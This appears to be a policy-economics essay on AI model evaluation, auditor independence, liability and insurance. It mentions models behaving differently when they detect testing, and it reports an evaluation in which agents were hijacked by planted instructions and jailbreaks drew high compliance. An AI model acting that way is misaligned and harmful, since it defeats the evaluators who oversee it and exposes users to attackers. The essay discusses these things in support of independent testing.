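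In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The stated reason was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption in access at 17 days.

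Seventeen days is a short time, but long enough for a developer to release a model. A British law could make access compulsory for companies that sell in Britain, but its force would be limited because most leading developers are American or Chinese and could launch later in Britain, or not at all.

The American centre is closer to the companies than the British institute is. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of the institute's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

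The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to suit the industry. Others think that being near the president could bring it more influence and perhaps more money. Both could easily happen. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make the centre harder to abolish, but it might not protect it from pressure over its findings.

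The EU has legal powers that the other two lack. Under the AI Act, the Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But the AI Office's staff of 125 includes lawyers and people who promote the use of AI, so only some of them could run such a test. The Commission seems to recognize this, since it has issued a tender for outside contractors.

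### Findings that developers had not published

In September 2025 the American centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The centre tested whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the material the agent was working on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed the malicious instructions twelve times as often, on average, as agents built on leading American models. When the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have published hijacking rates of its own.

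The evaluators did not need anyone's permission because DeepSeek publishes its weights. The finding was also easy for an American agency to publish because it embarrassed a foreign competitor. A better test of the centre's independence is whether it would publish something equally unflattering about an American company, but it is not currently publishing anything.

Public evaluators can also compare companies, which no single developer has much reason to do fairly. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government needs that number to estimate how long it has to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes freely available, and it doesn't appear in any one company's safety report.

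### Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

A government that doesn't want to do all the testing itself has two main alternatives. It can require developers to hire auditors, as Illinois does, or it can license private regulators and make each developer sign up with one.

| | State testing | Auditor paid by the developer | Licensed private regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through a compulsory fee | The developer | The developer |
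| Who chooses the evaluator | The government | The developer | The developer, from a list of licensed firms |
| Who sees the results | The government, which decides what to publish | The developer first, then whoever the law names | The private regulator, which must show the government enough to keep its licence |

The Federation of American Scientists says in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This slightly overstates the problem, given the British institute's work, but the conflict of interest is real, because an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason not to upset its client.

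Whether a company pays its evaluator matters less than whether it can choose one. American drug companies pay fees that cover nearly half of the Food and Drug Administration's budget, but a company that dislikes its reviewers can't take its application to another agency. Critics say the fees make the agency too attentive to the industry, but the agency doesn't lose a customer when it rejects a drug.

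Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, proposed the idea of licensed private regulators. She and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, developed it for AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private firms that can show they will achieve them. Every developer must buy regulatory services from one of these firms. The firms write the detailed rules, inspect developers, and compete on price and method. The government monitors the outcomes and withdraws the licence of any firm that falls short.

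Private regulators can pay market salaries and change their methods in weeks, but they may compete by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies, which bond sellers choose and pay, gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government's control of licences to keep private regulators from being lax. This works much better for frequent harms than for rare ones. A lax regulator's clients will have visibly more car crashes within a year, but catastrophes are different. Suppose each client of a strict regulator has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each client of a lax regulator has a 3% chance. If each regulator has five clients, then after five years the strict one has a 78% chance of a clean record and the lax one still has a 47% chance. The government would learn very little from a clean record, and by the time it learned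 anything from a bad one, the catastrophe would already have happened. For rare disasters, it therefore needs its own evaluators to inspect the private regulators' work directly.

### Auditing the auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to organise audits comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them.

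*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The regulator randomly assigned auditors to these plants instead of letting the plants pick. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers back-checked a random sample of plants by measuring the same pollutants again soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks also earned more.

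Under the old system, the audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Reported readings bunched just below the legal limit, as they would if auditors were inventing numbers to make plants appear compliant.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked in both groups of plants at the same time reported more honestly in the reformed group, so the improvement came from the rules and not from better auditors. Emissions from the reformed group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, roughly enough to make a previously average plant cleaner than 58% of its peers. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, whom the regulator was most likely to punish.

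This is unusually strong evidence, because the assignment was random and the researchers measured pollution themselves. It doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, since the reformed plants got all of them together. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that would act on a bad report, and Britain's institute, for example, can't act on one.

More inspections don't always help much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a later experiment in Gujarat, in which the same four economists worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at some plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. Inspectors who picked their own targets found more of the extreme violators, and the economists estimated that these visits cut pollution three times as much as random ones. Random assignment is therefore a poor way to choose which factories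 to inspect, even though it works well for choosing auditors.

An AI regulator could copy the central fund and the random assignment of auditors fairly easily, and the Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse, which would accredit and fund evaluators, would be a step towards this. Back-checks are harder to copy because two teams testing whether a model can help build a weapon may honestly disagree. By contrast, two engineers using the same instrument on the same chimney should get nearly the same reading, so a large difference is evidence of a lie. Few organisations could do the work, also, and if there are only three, choosing one at random does little to stop a developer from cultivating all three.

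### A test that a car could recognise

Honest evaluators can still get the wrong answer if the company knows exactly what they will do. American regulators tested cars' emissions on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test, partly by detecting that the wheels were turning while the steering wheel stayed still. The software ran the diesel engine's pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

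From the 2009 model year onwards, Volkswagen sold nearly half a million diesel cars in the United States, and about 11 million worldwide, with software that cheated on laboratory emissions tests. No laboratory inspector was corrupt, and repeating the test would have given the same clean result. In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for a nonprofit put portable instruments in the boots of diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They weren't looking for fraud. Their report came out in May 2014.

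Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator then ran its own tests and found that the update hadn't solved the problem. The regulator and the Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the readings, and in September 2015 it confessed. Outsiders had found the discrepancy, but getting the explanation required a public body with its own equipment and the power to keep new cars off the market.

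AI developers usually know which benchmarks an evaluator will use, and they can improve their scores on them without intending to cheat. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. An evaluator can keep some of its questions secret, change them often, and examine a sample of records from ordinary use to see how a model behaves outside tests. But secret questions prevent outsiders from criticising the test and developers from preparing for it. Publishing old questions once new ones replace them would mostly solve both problems.

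### Evaluators inside the labs

Unannounced checks are easier for evaluators who already work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law, and METR then spent eleven weeks there.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios story, the government could block training or releases, and a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before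 using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, economists' term for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. This can happen when large companies support expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford them, or when officials gradually come to see things as the companies do.

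The first danger depends on who must host evaluators and who pays for them. If hosting costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion and 4% for one with $500 million. Exempting small developers, or funding the evaluators publicly, would remove most of the larger developer's advantage. The compulsory wait is more suspicious. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another and both must wait 75 days after each new model. The second company starts and finishes its wait three months after the first, so the leader keeps its lead, with less risk of being overtaken. Developers the law doesn't cover would gain, though. The British institute measured a four-to-seven-month lead over open-weight models in hacking, and delaying American releases by two or three months would use up between about a quarter and three-quarters of it.

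Embedded evaluators are more exposed to the second danger. They share offices with the people they assess, depend on them for explanations and may hope to work for them later. METR had to disclose that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of its team. American nuclear regulators also station inspectors on site, and move them to a different plant after some years for this reason. An AI evaluation body could rotate its staff in the same way. It could also bar them from joining a company they had recently assessed, though the ban would make recruitment even harder.

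One can share Sacks's suspicion and want more regulation because of it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Sacks had argued that it should in an earlier CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

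Leaving safety to developers gives them the power they would have gained by capturing a regulator. The risk of capture is a good objection to a law that lets developers choose their evaluators, write the tests or approve what the evaluators publish, but a much weaker one to evaluators whom a government selects and pays.

### Salaries, secrets and leaks

Public evaluators pay less than the companies they examine. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the British institute has brought top technical people into government, so lower salaries don't prevent recruitment. But people who come for the mission or the experience can leave at any time, and the companies are their obvious next employers.

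METR's assessment of Anthropic, mainly on one question, took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly 0.6 of a person-year. At that rate, examining four developers on six such questions twice a year would take 48 assessments and only about 29 people. At $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost around $11.5 million, excluding computing power. That is more than the American centre's whole budget but less than a sixth of its British counterpart's. This is a rough estimate, and assessments that involve laboratory work or months of attacks on a model's safeguards would cost far more. Still, the American shortage of evaluators seems to result more from a choice about spending than from a lack of money.

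Governments can also become dependent on developers' donations. Britain is setting up a laboratory to detect biological threats with AI. The government is contributing £100 million, and HM Treasury says that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory won't evaluate those companies, but a ministry that relies on their support for one institution may hesitate to let another publish findings that damage them.

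Every additional body with access to an unreleased model is another place from which someone could steal the model or leak its test results. The White House's argument on this point was reasonable, even if its timing cut off the most experienced testers. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and taking no copies, but a government's best questions about weapons may draw on secret intelligence, and running them on a company's computers reveals them to the company. The safest arrangement is probably a secure facility that neither side controls alone, which is slow and expensive to build.

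Secrecy also hides bad work, because if an evaluator publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether officials missed a danger or ignored one. Publishing the verdict, the general method and the evaluator's confidence would rarely help an attacker, so there is little excuse for withholding them.

### When spot checks are enough

Suppose a private auditor gains $2 million by passing a model that should have failed, because failing it would lose the developer's business. If a government re-test exposes the false pass, the auditor loses a licence worth $10 million. An honest audit is then more profitable once the chance of exposure is above one in five. If a re-test always catches a false pass, the government needs to repeat just over 20% of the audits, so a small public team can deter false passes across a large private industry.

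If a re-test catches only half of false passes, the share of audits that must be repeated rises to just over 40%. If it catches one in ten, repeating every audit still isn't enough. Catastrophic risks are closer to this second case, because even good evaluators often can't be certain that a colleague was wrong. The government then has to remove the $2 million temptation instead of trying to outweigh it, either by assigning and paying the auditors, as Gujarat did, or by employing the evaluators directly.

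Assigned private auditors seem good enough for most failures that many firms know how to test for, such as leaks of customer data and insecure code. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help build an industry of such auditors, with an official accreditor certifying the firms. The case for state evaluators is stronger where a test uses secret intelligence, or where so few organisations can run it that assigning them at random would make little difference. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons meet both conditions. A public evaluator would find the science as hard as a private one would, and ministers might pressure it, but it wouldn't lose a client by reporting bad news.

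## Does a third failure need a third policy instrument?

The argument for a third instrument has three steps:

1. A government needs at least one independent instrument for each independent target, which is Tinbergen's rule.
2. Closing the information gap is an independent target, alongside reducing harm from AI and increasing safety research.
3. So a government needs a third instrument to close the gap.

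The argument depends on its second step, because the first is sound arithmetic and the third follows from the other two. A target is something the government wants for its own sake. Customers' ignorance causes losses even when AI harms no outsiders, but a regulator wants developers' test results only to reduce harm, so obtaining them is not a separate target.

Even for customers, the real target is for worthwhile sales to go ahead. In the lemons market, a subsidy of 11 on every sale achieved that without anyone learning which models were safe.

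The regulator may still need the information. In Tinbergen's equations for the steel industry, *a* and *c* measure how strongly the tax affects emissions and research. A tax on AI developers' computing power might barely affect harm or research, in which case *a* and *c* would both be close to zero. The government would then have two targets but only one working instrument, the research subsidy. If it knew which models were dangerous, it could tax the danger instead and have two working instruments again.

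The value of such information depends on the regulator's power to act on it. In the earlier example with well-informed customers, telling safe models from unsafe ones was worth 1,000 to a regulator that could stop the unsafe sales. An evaluator that can't stop a release achieves none of that gain unless it persuades someone else to act.

### Fixing one failure while another remains

Tinbergen's rule assumes that the government can use every instrument it needs. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster considered what happens when it can't. They showed that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting all the others may no longer be its best option. In a history of the article, Gradoz describes its impact on economics as profound.

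Suppose half of 100 AI models are reliable and customers can't tell which. With the same values and costs as in the earlier lemons market, only the unreliable models sell, for a total gain of 500. Now suppose reliable models are more useful to criminals, so each one sold does 40 of harm to outsiders, while unreliable models do none.

If a disclosure law lets customers identify the reliable models, all 100 models sell and the gain from trade rises to 1,500. Harm to outsiders rises from zero to 2,000, so society has a net loss of 500. The lemons problem had accidentally kept the reliable but dangerous models off the market. In this example, disclosure makes things worse whenever a reliable model does more than 20 of harm, because its sale adds only 20 to the gain from trade.

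The result reverses when customers and outsiders want the same thing. In the earlier example, unsafe models were bad for customers and each did 50 of harm to outsiders. Informing customers would cut society's loss in that example from 2,000 to 1,000, because the safe models would return to the market. Secure code is probably a similar case, since it benefits both the customer and the public. A model that can work on a long hacking task without making mistakes is more like the reliable models that criminals want.

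*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a critique on the website of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, dismisses the theory as "filling imaginary economic boxes". That's a fair criticism of the invented figure of 40, since nobody has measured how much more harm a reliable model does. The theory is more useful as a warning than as a way to choose a policy.

*Second-best theory and the use of multiple policy instruments* (Bennear and Stavins, 2007) argues that several instruments can be the best response to a single environmental problem in two kinds of case. The first is when there are several market failures and the government can correct only some of them at a time. The second is when the government faces a constraint it can't remove, often a political one.

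AI regulation seems to fit both cases. Nobody can measure the expected harm from a frontier model well enough to tax it, and American states have set maximum fines that are tiny compared with the possible damage. A reporting duty can partly make up for the missing price on harm, even if information isn't a policy target in its own right. This is a better argument for an extra instrument than the three-step one because it doesn't depend on the doubtful second step.

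A third failure doesn't justify every extra rule, and Bennear and Stavins caution that many instruments in use may have no such justification. Resources for the Future's *Mixing and Matching Electricity Sector Policies* also warns against badly chosen combinations, though it finds that a few well-chosen policies can complement a price on emissions. Suppose a government caps emissions at 100 tonnes with tradable permits and then orders one power station to cut 10 tonnes. The power station sells its spare permits, other firms emit the 10 tonnes, and the total is still 100, probably at a higher cost. Information duties could be equally redundant if developers already paid for all the harm they caused.

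### Leaving the information with the developer

Liability is the main alternative to closing the information gap. A developer that has to pay for the harm its models do has a reason to act on everything it knows about them, whether or not the regulator knows any of it. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

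Developers' knowledge of their own models is a reason to prefer liability. Liability also has an advantage over the taxes that Weitzman studied, because a regulator must set a tax before anyone knows how much harm there will be, while a court can usually wait until the harm is known.

Liability can fail on the second and third conditions. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives an example in which an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only that the figures are spread evenly across that range. If the regulator must set one standard of care for all firms, the best it can do is require each to spend $86.12, which is too much for the safer firms and too little for the more dangerous ones.

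| Each firm's assets | Chance that victims sue | Which works better alone | Best standard if firms are also liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, using both liability and a standard is better than using either alone. The fear of paying damages makes most firms spend more than the standard requires, so the regulator can relax it. In the first row, the standard affects only firms that would do less than about $13,000 of harm. In the last row, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, so it adds nothing.

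For AI, this supports requiring a fairly modest safeguard of every developer and using liability to make the riskier ones do more. Shavell also considers a risk that the regulator understands and the firms don't. With the assets and lawsuits in the first row, the best standard alongside liability rises from zero to $81 as the extra harm known only to the regulator rises from zero to $20,000. He has in mind information too technical to pass on, but an intelligence agency's secrets about weapons would have the same effect.

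AI does badly on the third condition because victims often won't know whom to sue, as Hugging Face didn't at first. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) proposes a tax to make up for the lawsuits that never happen. If a model has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 of harm and victims would sue 60% of the time, liability costs the developer 6 on average, and a tax of 4 covers the rest of the expected harm. But to set that tax, the government must estimate the expected harm, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

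Liability can cost less to administer than regulation. Shavell (2012) compares regulation with the negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Regulators have to check firms whether or not anything goes wrong, while courts investigate only after harm has happened, so they can spend more on each investigation. Suppose inspecting 100 developers costs 5 each per year, or 500 in total. If only one developer's model caused an accident that year, a court could spend 100 investigating that developer, and the total would still be 400 lower.

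That investigation needs evidence, though, and the court won't have it if the developer deleted its logs or can't reconstruct which version of a model was running. So even a government that relies on liability probably needs to require record-keeping and have some way to trace an agent to its owner.

Courts also make mistakes. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, both courts and regulators sometimes misjudge which precautions a firm should take. They find that replacing lawsuits with regulation can be better when the activity's benefits to society exceed the harm a careless firm might do. For instance, the developer of a useful medical AI might keep it off the market for fear of a wrong verdict. Letting the developer rely on a regulator's approval would remove that fear, but the regulator would again need to know whether the AI was safe.

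### When the developer can't pay

Suppose a precaution costs 5 and removes a 1% chance of causing 1,000 in harm. It prevents 10 in harm on average, so it is worth taking. But a firm with assets of 100 can't pay more than 100 in damages, so the precaution saves the firm only 1 on average, and the firm won't take it.

Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay in full what a court might order. In this example, the precaution pays for itself only if the firm has assets of at least 500. If victims sue only 60% of the time, the firm needs about 833.

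The negligence rule gives poorer firms a stronger incentive to take the precaution. Suppose the precaution cuts the chance of an accident from 3% to 2%. A firm that must pay for every accident avoids only a third of its expected damages by taking it. Under the negligence rule, the firm avoids all of them, because it has taken reasonable care. The precaution is then worthwhile for any firm with assets above about 167. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this advantage is general. But a court can apply the negligence rule only if it can find out whether the firm took the precaution, so the rule requires more information than one that makes firms pay for every accident.

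Large developers have enough money to pay for most accidents, but perhaps not for a catastrophe. If an accident killed a million people, and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. A developer with $100 billion would treat this as a loss of $100 billion. A safeguard that removed a one-in-10,000 chance of the accident would be worth $1 billion to society and $10 million to the developer. The developer might also choose to build riskier models. Shavell gives the similar example of an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

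### Compulsory insurance

Firms with few assets have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of liability cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear. Shavell finds that people in this position won't buy any cover if they are indifferent to risk, and may not buy any even if they dislike it.

The government could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is $1,000. With a compulsory $500,000 policy, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. The person therefore thinks harder about whether the activity is worth it.

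Whether insurance also makes firms more careful depends on what the insurer can see. Suppose the firm with assets of 100 must insure against the full 1,000. If the insurer can see that the firm has taken the precaution, it can lower the premium by 10, so the firm will spend 5 on the precaution. If the insurer can't see it, the premium stays the same and the precaution saves the firm nothing. The firm is then less careful than it would be without insurance, when the precaution would save it 1 and be worth taking if it cost 0.5.

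Shavell finds that when insurers can't observe how careful firms are, requiring firms to own a minimum amount of assets may be better than requiring them to buy liability insurance. An asset requirement keeps out the firms with the least to lose without weakening anyone's incentive to be careful, but it also excludes some small firms whose work is worth the risk. This exclusion might matter less than usual for frontier AI, because training a frontier model already takes a lot of money.

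Insurers mostly face the same gap as regulators. Tomei and colleagues describe how American property insurers raised premiums in areas prone to natural disasters, and owners responded with measures such as fitting new roofs. An insurer can inspect a roof, but it has much more trouble judging whether a developer's staff really tried to find a model's dangerous abilities. That problem is closer to Shavell's example of an insurer that can't tell how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. Tomei and colleagues add that AI models are opaque and liability law is still uncertain, so insurers would struggle to price the risk even if the developer cooperated.

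If insurance is compulsory, an insurer has more leverage than a regulator that can only ask for information, because the insurer can refuse to cover a developer that won't open its files, and the developer then can't operate. Cyber insurers already turn away customers with poor security or charge them more. But a competing insurer may ask fewer questions to win the business, and no insurer could pay out $10 trillion. Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, which pass an insurer's largest losses on to investors. The bonds would bring in more money, but the investors would know even less about the developer than the insurer does.

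Compulsory insurance therefore seems promising for accidents whose damages are large but can still be paid, especially where an insurer can check the developer's precautions. It doesn't remove the need to close the information gap, because someone must still give the insurer the information it lacks.

### When more information hurts

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem that might suggest a regulator can't lose by knowing more. He showed that if adding random noise to one source of information would reproduce another, anyone making a decision can do at least as well with the first source as with the second, whatever they want to achieve.

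Suppose a regulator must approve or ban a model that is equally likely to be safe, with a gain of 20, or unsafe, with a loss of 40. With no test, approving it loses 10 on average, so the regulator bans it and gets zero. With a test that is right 90% of the time, the regulator can approve models that pass, gaining 9 on average from the safe ones and losing 2 from the unsafe ones, so the test is worth 7. If someone reversed 37.5% of the results at random, the test would be right only 60% of the time. Approving models that passed would then lose 2 on average, so the regulator would ignore the test and ban the model, leaving it no better or worse off than with no test.

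The theorem covers one person making one decision, where nobody else changes their behaviour because of what that person will learn. But developers do respond to what regulators will learn. For instance, a duty to publish test results can lead them to run fewer tests.

Information about costs causes a similar problem. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year, and $12 million of engineering work would cut that to $2 million. Over two years the developer would save $16 million, so the work is worth doing. But if the regulator sees the lower cost after a year and demands another safeguard costing $8 million, the developer saves only $8 million in total and loses $4 million on the work. The developer will then either hide the saving or not do the work, which would have made the safeguard cheaper and which it would have done if the regulator could not see its costs.

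The regulator could promise not to tighten the rule, but once it knows that the developer can afford a stricter one, it will want to break the promise. One solution is to fix the rule for several years. British regulators of water and energy networks set price limits years in advance, which lets companies keep some of what they save before the next review. This is harder for AI, where a rule fixed for five years would probably be badly out of date by the second year.

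Better information can also make a regulator's threats less credible. Suppose a regulator says it will suspend any developer whose model causes a serious incident. If the regulator can see afterwards that the developer was unlucky, it will be tempted to forgive the incident, and developers will put effort into looking unlucky. A regulator that can't tell bad luck from carelessness will find it easier to carry out the threat, but it will sometimes punish a careful developer.

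These are better reasons to restrict how a regulator uses cost figures than to keep it ignorant of danger. There is no comparable benefit in a regulator not knowing that a model can help someone build a weapon. So it makes sense to collect evidence about capabilities and failures widely, and to decide in advance how information about costs can affect the rules.

### One information instrument or three

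Disclosure, incident reporting and public evaluation each close a different part of the gap.

| Part of the gap | Mandated disclosure | Incident reporting | Public evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of tests the company has run | Yes, and this is what it does best | No | Can check whether the results are right |
| Dangers nobody has tested for | No | Yes, once a failure happens and someone notices | Some of them, with new tests |
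| How much care the company takes | Only its own account | Partly, after a failure | Yes, if evaluators can work inside the company |
| What customers and insurers can't see | Yes, if the disclosure reaches them | Not much, because most reports are confidential | Only if the government shares the findings |

If the goal is to reduce harm to outsiders, these three measures are parts of one instrument, because none of them reduces harm until somebody acts on the information. A government with all three but no power over releases could still lack an instrument it needs. If the goal is to close the information gap itself, they are three separate instruments, because disclosure can't reveal a failure that the company never tested for, and incident reports can't show what an unreleased model can do.

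Disclosure duties, outside evaluations and incident reports also make up for one another's weaknesses. Evaluators who run their own tests reduce the damage when a disclosure duty discourages companies from testing. Evaluators can also use a disclosed list of internal models to decide what to ask for, and incident reports to decide which new tests to write.

The independence of disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation depends on the developer's honesty. Suppose that, when the developer is honest, each reveals half of a model's dangerous flaws, independently of the others. One flaw in eight then escapes all three. A dishonest developer can defeat both disclosure and incident reporting, so half of the flaws escape because only the evaluators can find them. If the evaluators need the developer's invitation, the developer can keep them out too, and the regulator may learn of none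 of the flaws.

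## How does the gap change the split between safety research and regulation?

A government that wants to reduce harm from AI can pay for research that makes safeguards cheaper or pay to find out which developers need them. The two-failure model leaves out the second kind of spending because a climate regulator can already work out a factory's emissions from the fuel it burns. An AI regulator has to pay for its measurements, and their value depends heavily on how much the safeguards cost.

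### One risky developer in five

A small model with invented numbers shows why. One developer in five is risky and will do 40 units of harm to outsiders unless it adopts a safeguard, which would prevent all of it. The other four will do none. The regulator knows these odds but can't tell which developers are risky. With no rule, the expected harm is 8 units per developer.

The regulator can impose a blanket rule, which demands the safeguard from every developer whatever its risk. Or it can impose a targeted rule, which demands the safeguard only where evidence shows high risk. The evidence comes from a test that catches 80% of risky developers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Among 100 developers, the test flags 16 of the 20 risky ones and 8 of the 80 safe ones, so 24 have to pay for the safeguard. If the safeguard costs *c*, the gains per developer, compared with having no rule, are:

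- blanket rule = 8 − *c*
- targeted rule = 6.4 − 0.24 × *c*

The regulator picks the better rule, or no rule if both would do more harm than good.

| Cost of the safeguard | Blanket rule | Targeted rule | Best result without the test | Best result with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −22 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | −12 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.96 | 2 | 4.96 |

These figures leave out the cost of the research and the test, so they are the most a government should pay for them.

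### An expensive safeguard

At a cost of 30, neither rule is worth imposing. The targeted rule comes close, but a third of the developers it covers are safe, so the money they spend complying is wasted.

Suppose research could cut the safeguard's cost from 30 to 20. Without the test, the regulator would still have only the blanket rule, which loses 12, so the research would bring no benefit. The test would also bring no benefit if the safeguard still cost 30. With both, the targeted rule gains 1.6 per developer. The research and the test are therefore what economists call complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable.

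A finance ministry that assessed the two proposals separately would therefore reject both, and each rejection would look correct. With 50 developers, the research and the test together would be worth 80. If the research cost 40 and the test 20, the ministry would have turned down a net gain of 20.

### A cheaper safeguard

At a cost of 10, the test alone gains 4. Research that cuts the cost to 6 makes the blanket rule worth imposing and gains 2 without the test. Together they gain 4.96, less than the sum of 6, so they are partial substitutes, and each still adds something once the other exists, but less than it would alone. The research, for example, adds only 0.96 if the regulator already has the test, compared with 2 if it doesn't.

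The test and the safety research overlap because both reduce the money that safe developers waste on the safeguard. The test exempts most of those developers, and the research lowers what each of them pays.

The test is worth most, 4.48 per developer, when the safeguard costs 8, the point at which requiring it of every developer just breaks even. The test is worth nothing if the safeguard costs more than about 26.7, because even flagged developers are then not dangerous enough to justify it. It is also worth nothing if the safeguard costs less than about 2.1. The regulator may then as well require the safeguard of everyone, because the test would miss 4 risky developers for every 100 tested, and the harm they did would exceed the savings from exempting the developers it cleared.

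Keeping logs is probably cheap enough for a blanket rule. Holding back a finished model for several months is expensive, so a regulator would want good evidence before demanding it. That evidence would also make research into quicker ways of making the model safe more valuable.

The size of the harm matters as much as the cost of the safeguard. If each risky developer did 400 of harm instead of 40, a blanket rule would gain 50 per developer even if the safeguard cost 30. Using the test would raise the gain to 56.8. Research that cut the safeguard's cost to 20 would raise the gain to 60 without any test, and adding the test wouldn't raise it further. A mediocre test is less useful against catastrophes because the cases it misses do so much damage. This favours cheap safeguards for every developer, at least until tests improve.

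The model assumes that the regulator knows how many developers are risky and how much harm they would do. For frontier AI, nobody knows either number, and a regulator that badly underestimated them would choose the wrong rule. The model also assumes that developers can't influence the test, although a developer that knows the questions can prepare for them.

### A test without the power to act

The test's gain of 4 depends on the regulator having the power to make flagged developers adopt the safeguard. Without that power the gain would be zero, and if the regulator could make only half of them adopt it, the gain would be 2. Spending on information therefore helps only if the regulator has some authority, or at least if somebody else will act on the results.

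Research depends less on authority than regulation does. Suppose a risky developer knows that it is risky and expects to bear a fifth of the harm, or 8, through lawsuits and lost business. Without a legal requirement, it won't pay 10 for a safeguard, but it will pay 6. Research that cuts the cost from 10 to 6 therefore gains 6.8 per developer without a rule or a test. This is more than the targeted rule gains at the same cost, because the developers who adopt the safeguard are exactly the ones who need it.

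This works only if developers know their own risk. A developer that thought it had the same one-in-five chance as everyone else would expect to lose 1.6 and wouldn't pay 6 to avoid it. Still, a government with weak powers has some reason to put a larger share of its money into research, and one that has just gained the power to stop a release has a reason to spend more on testing.

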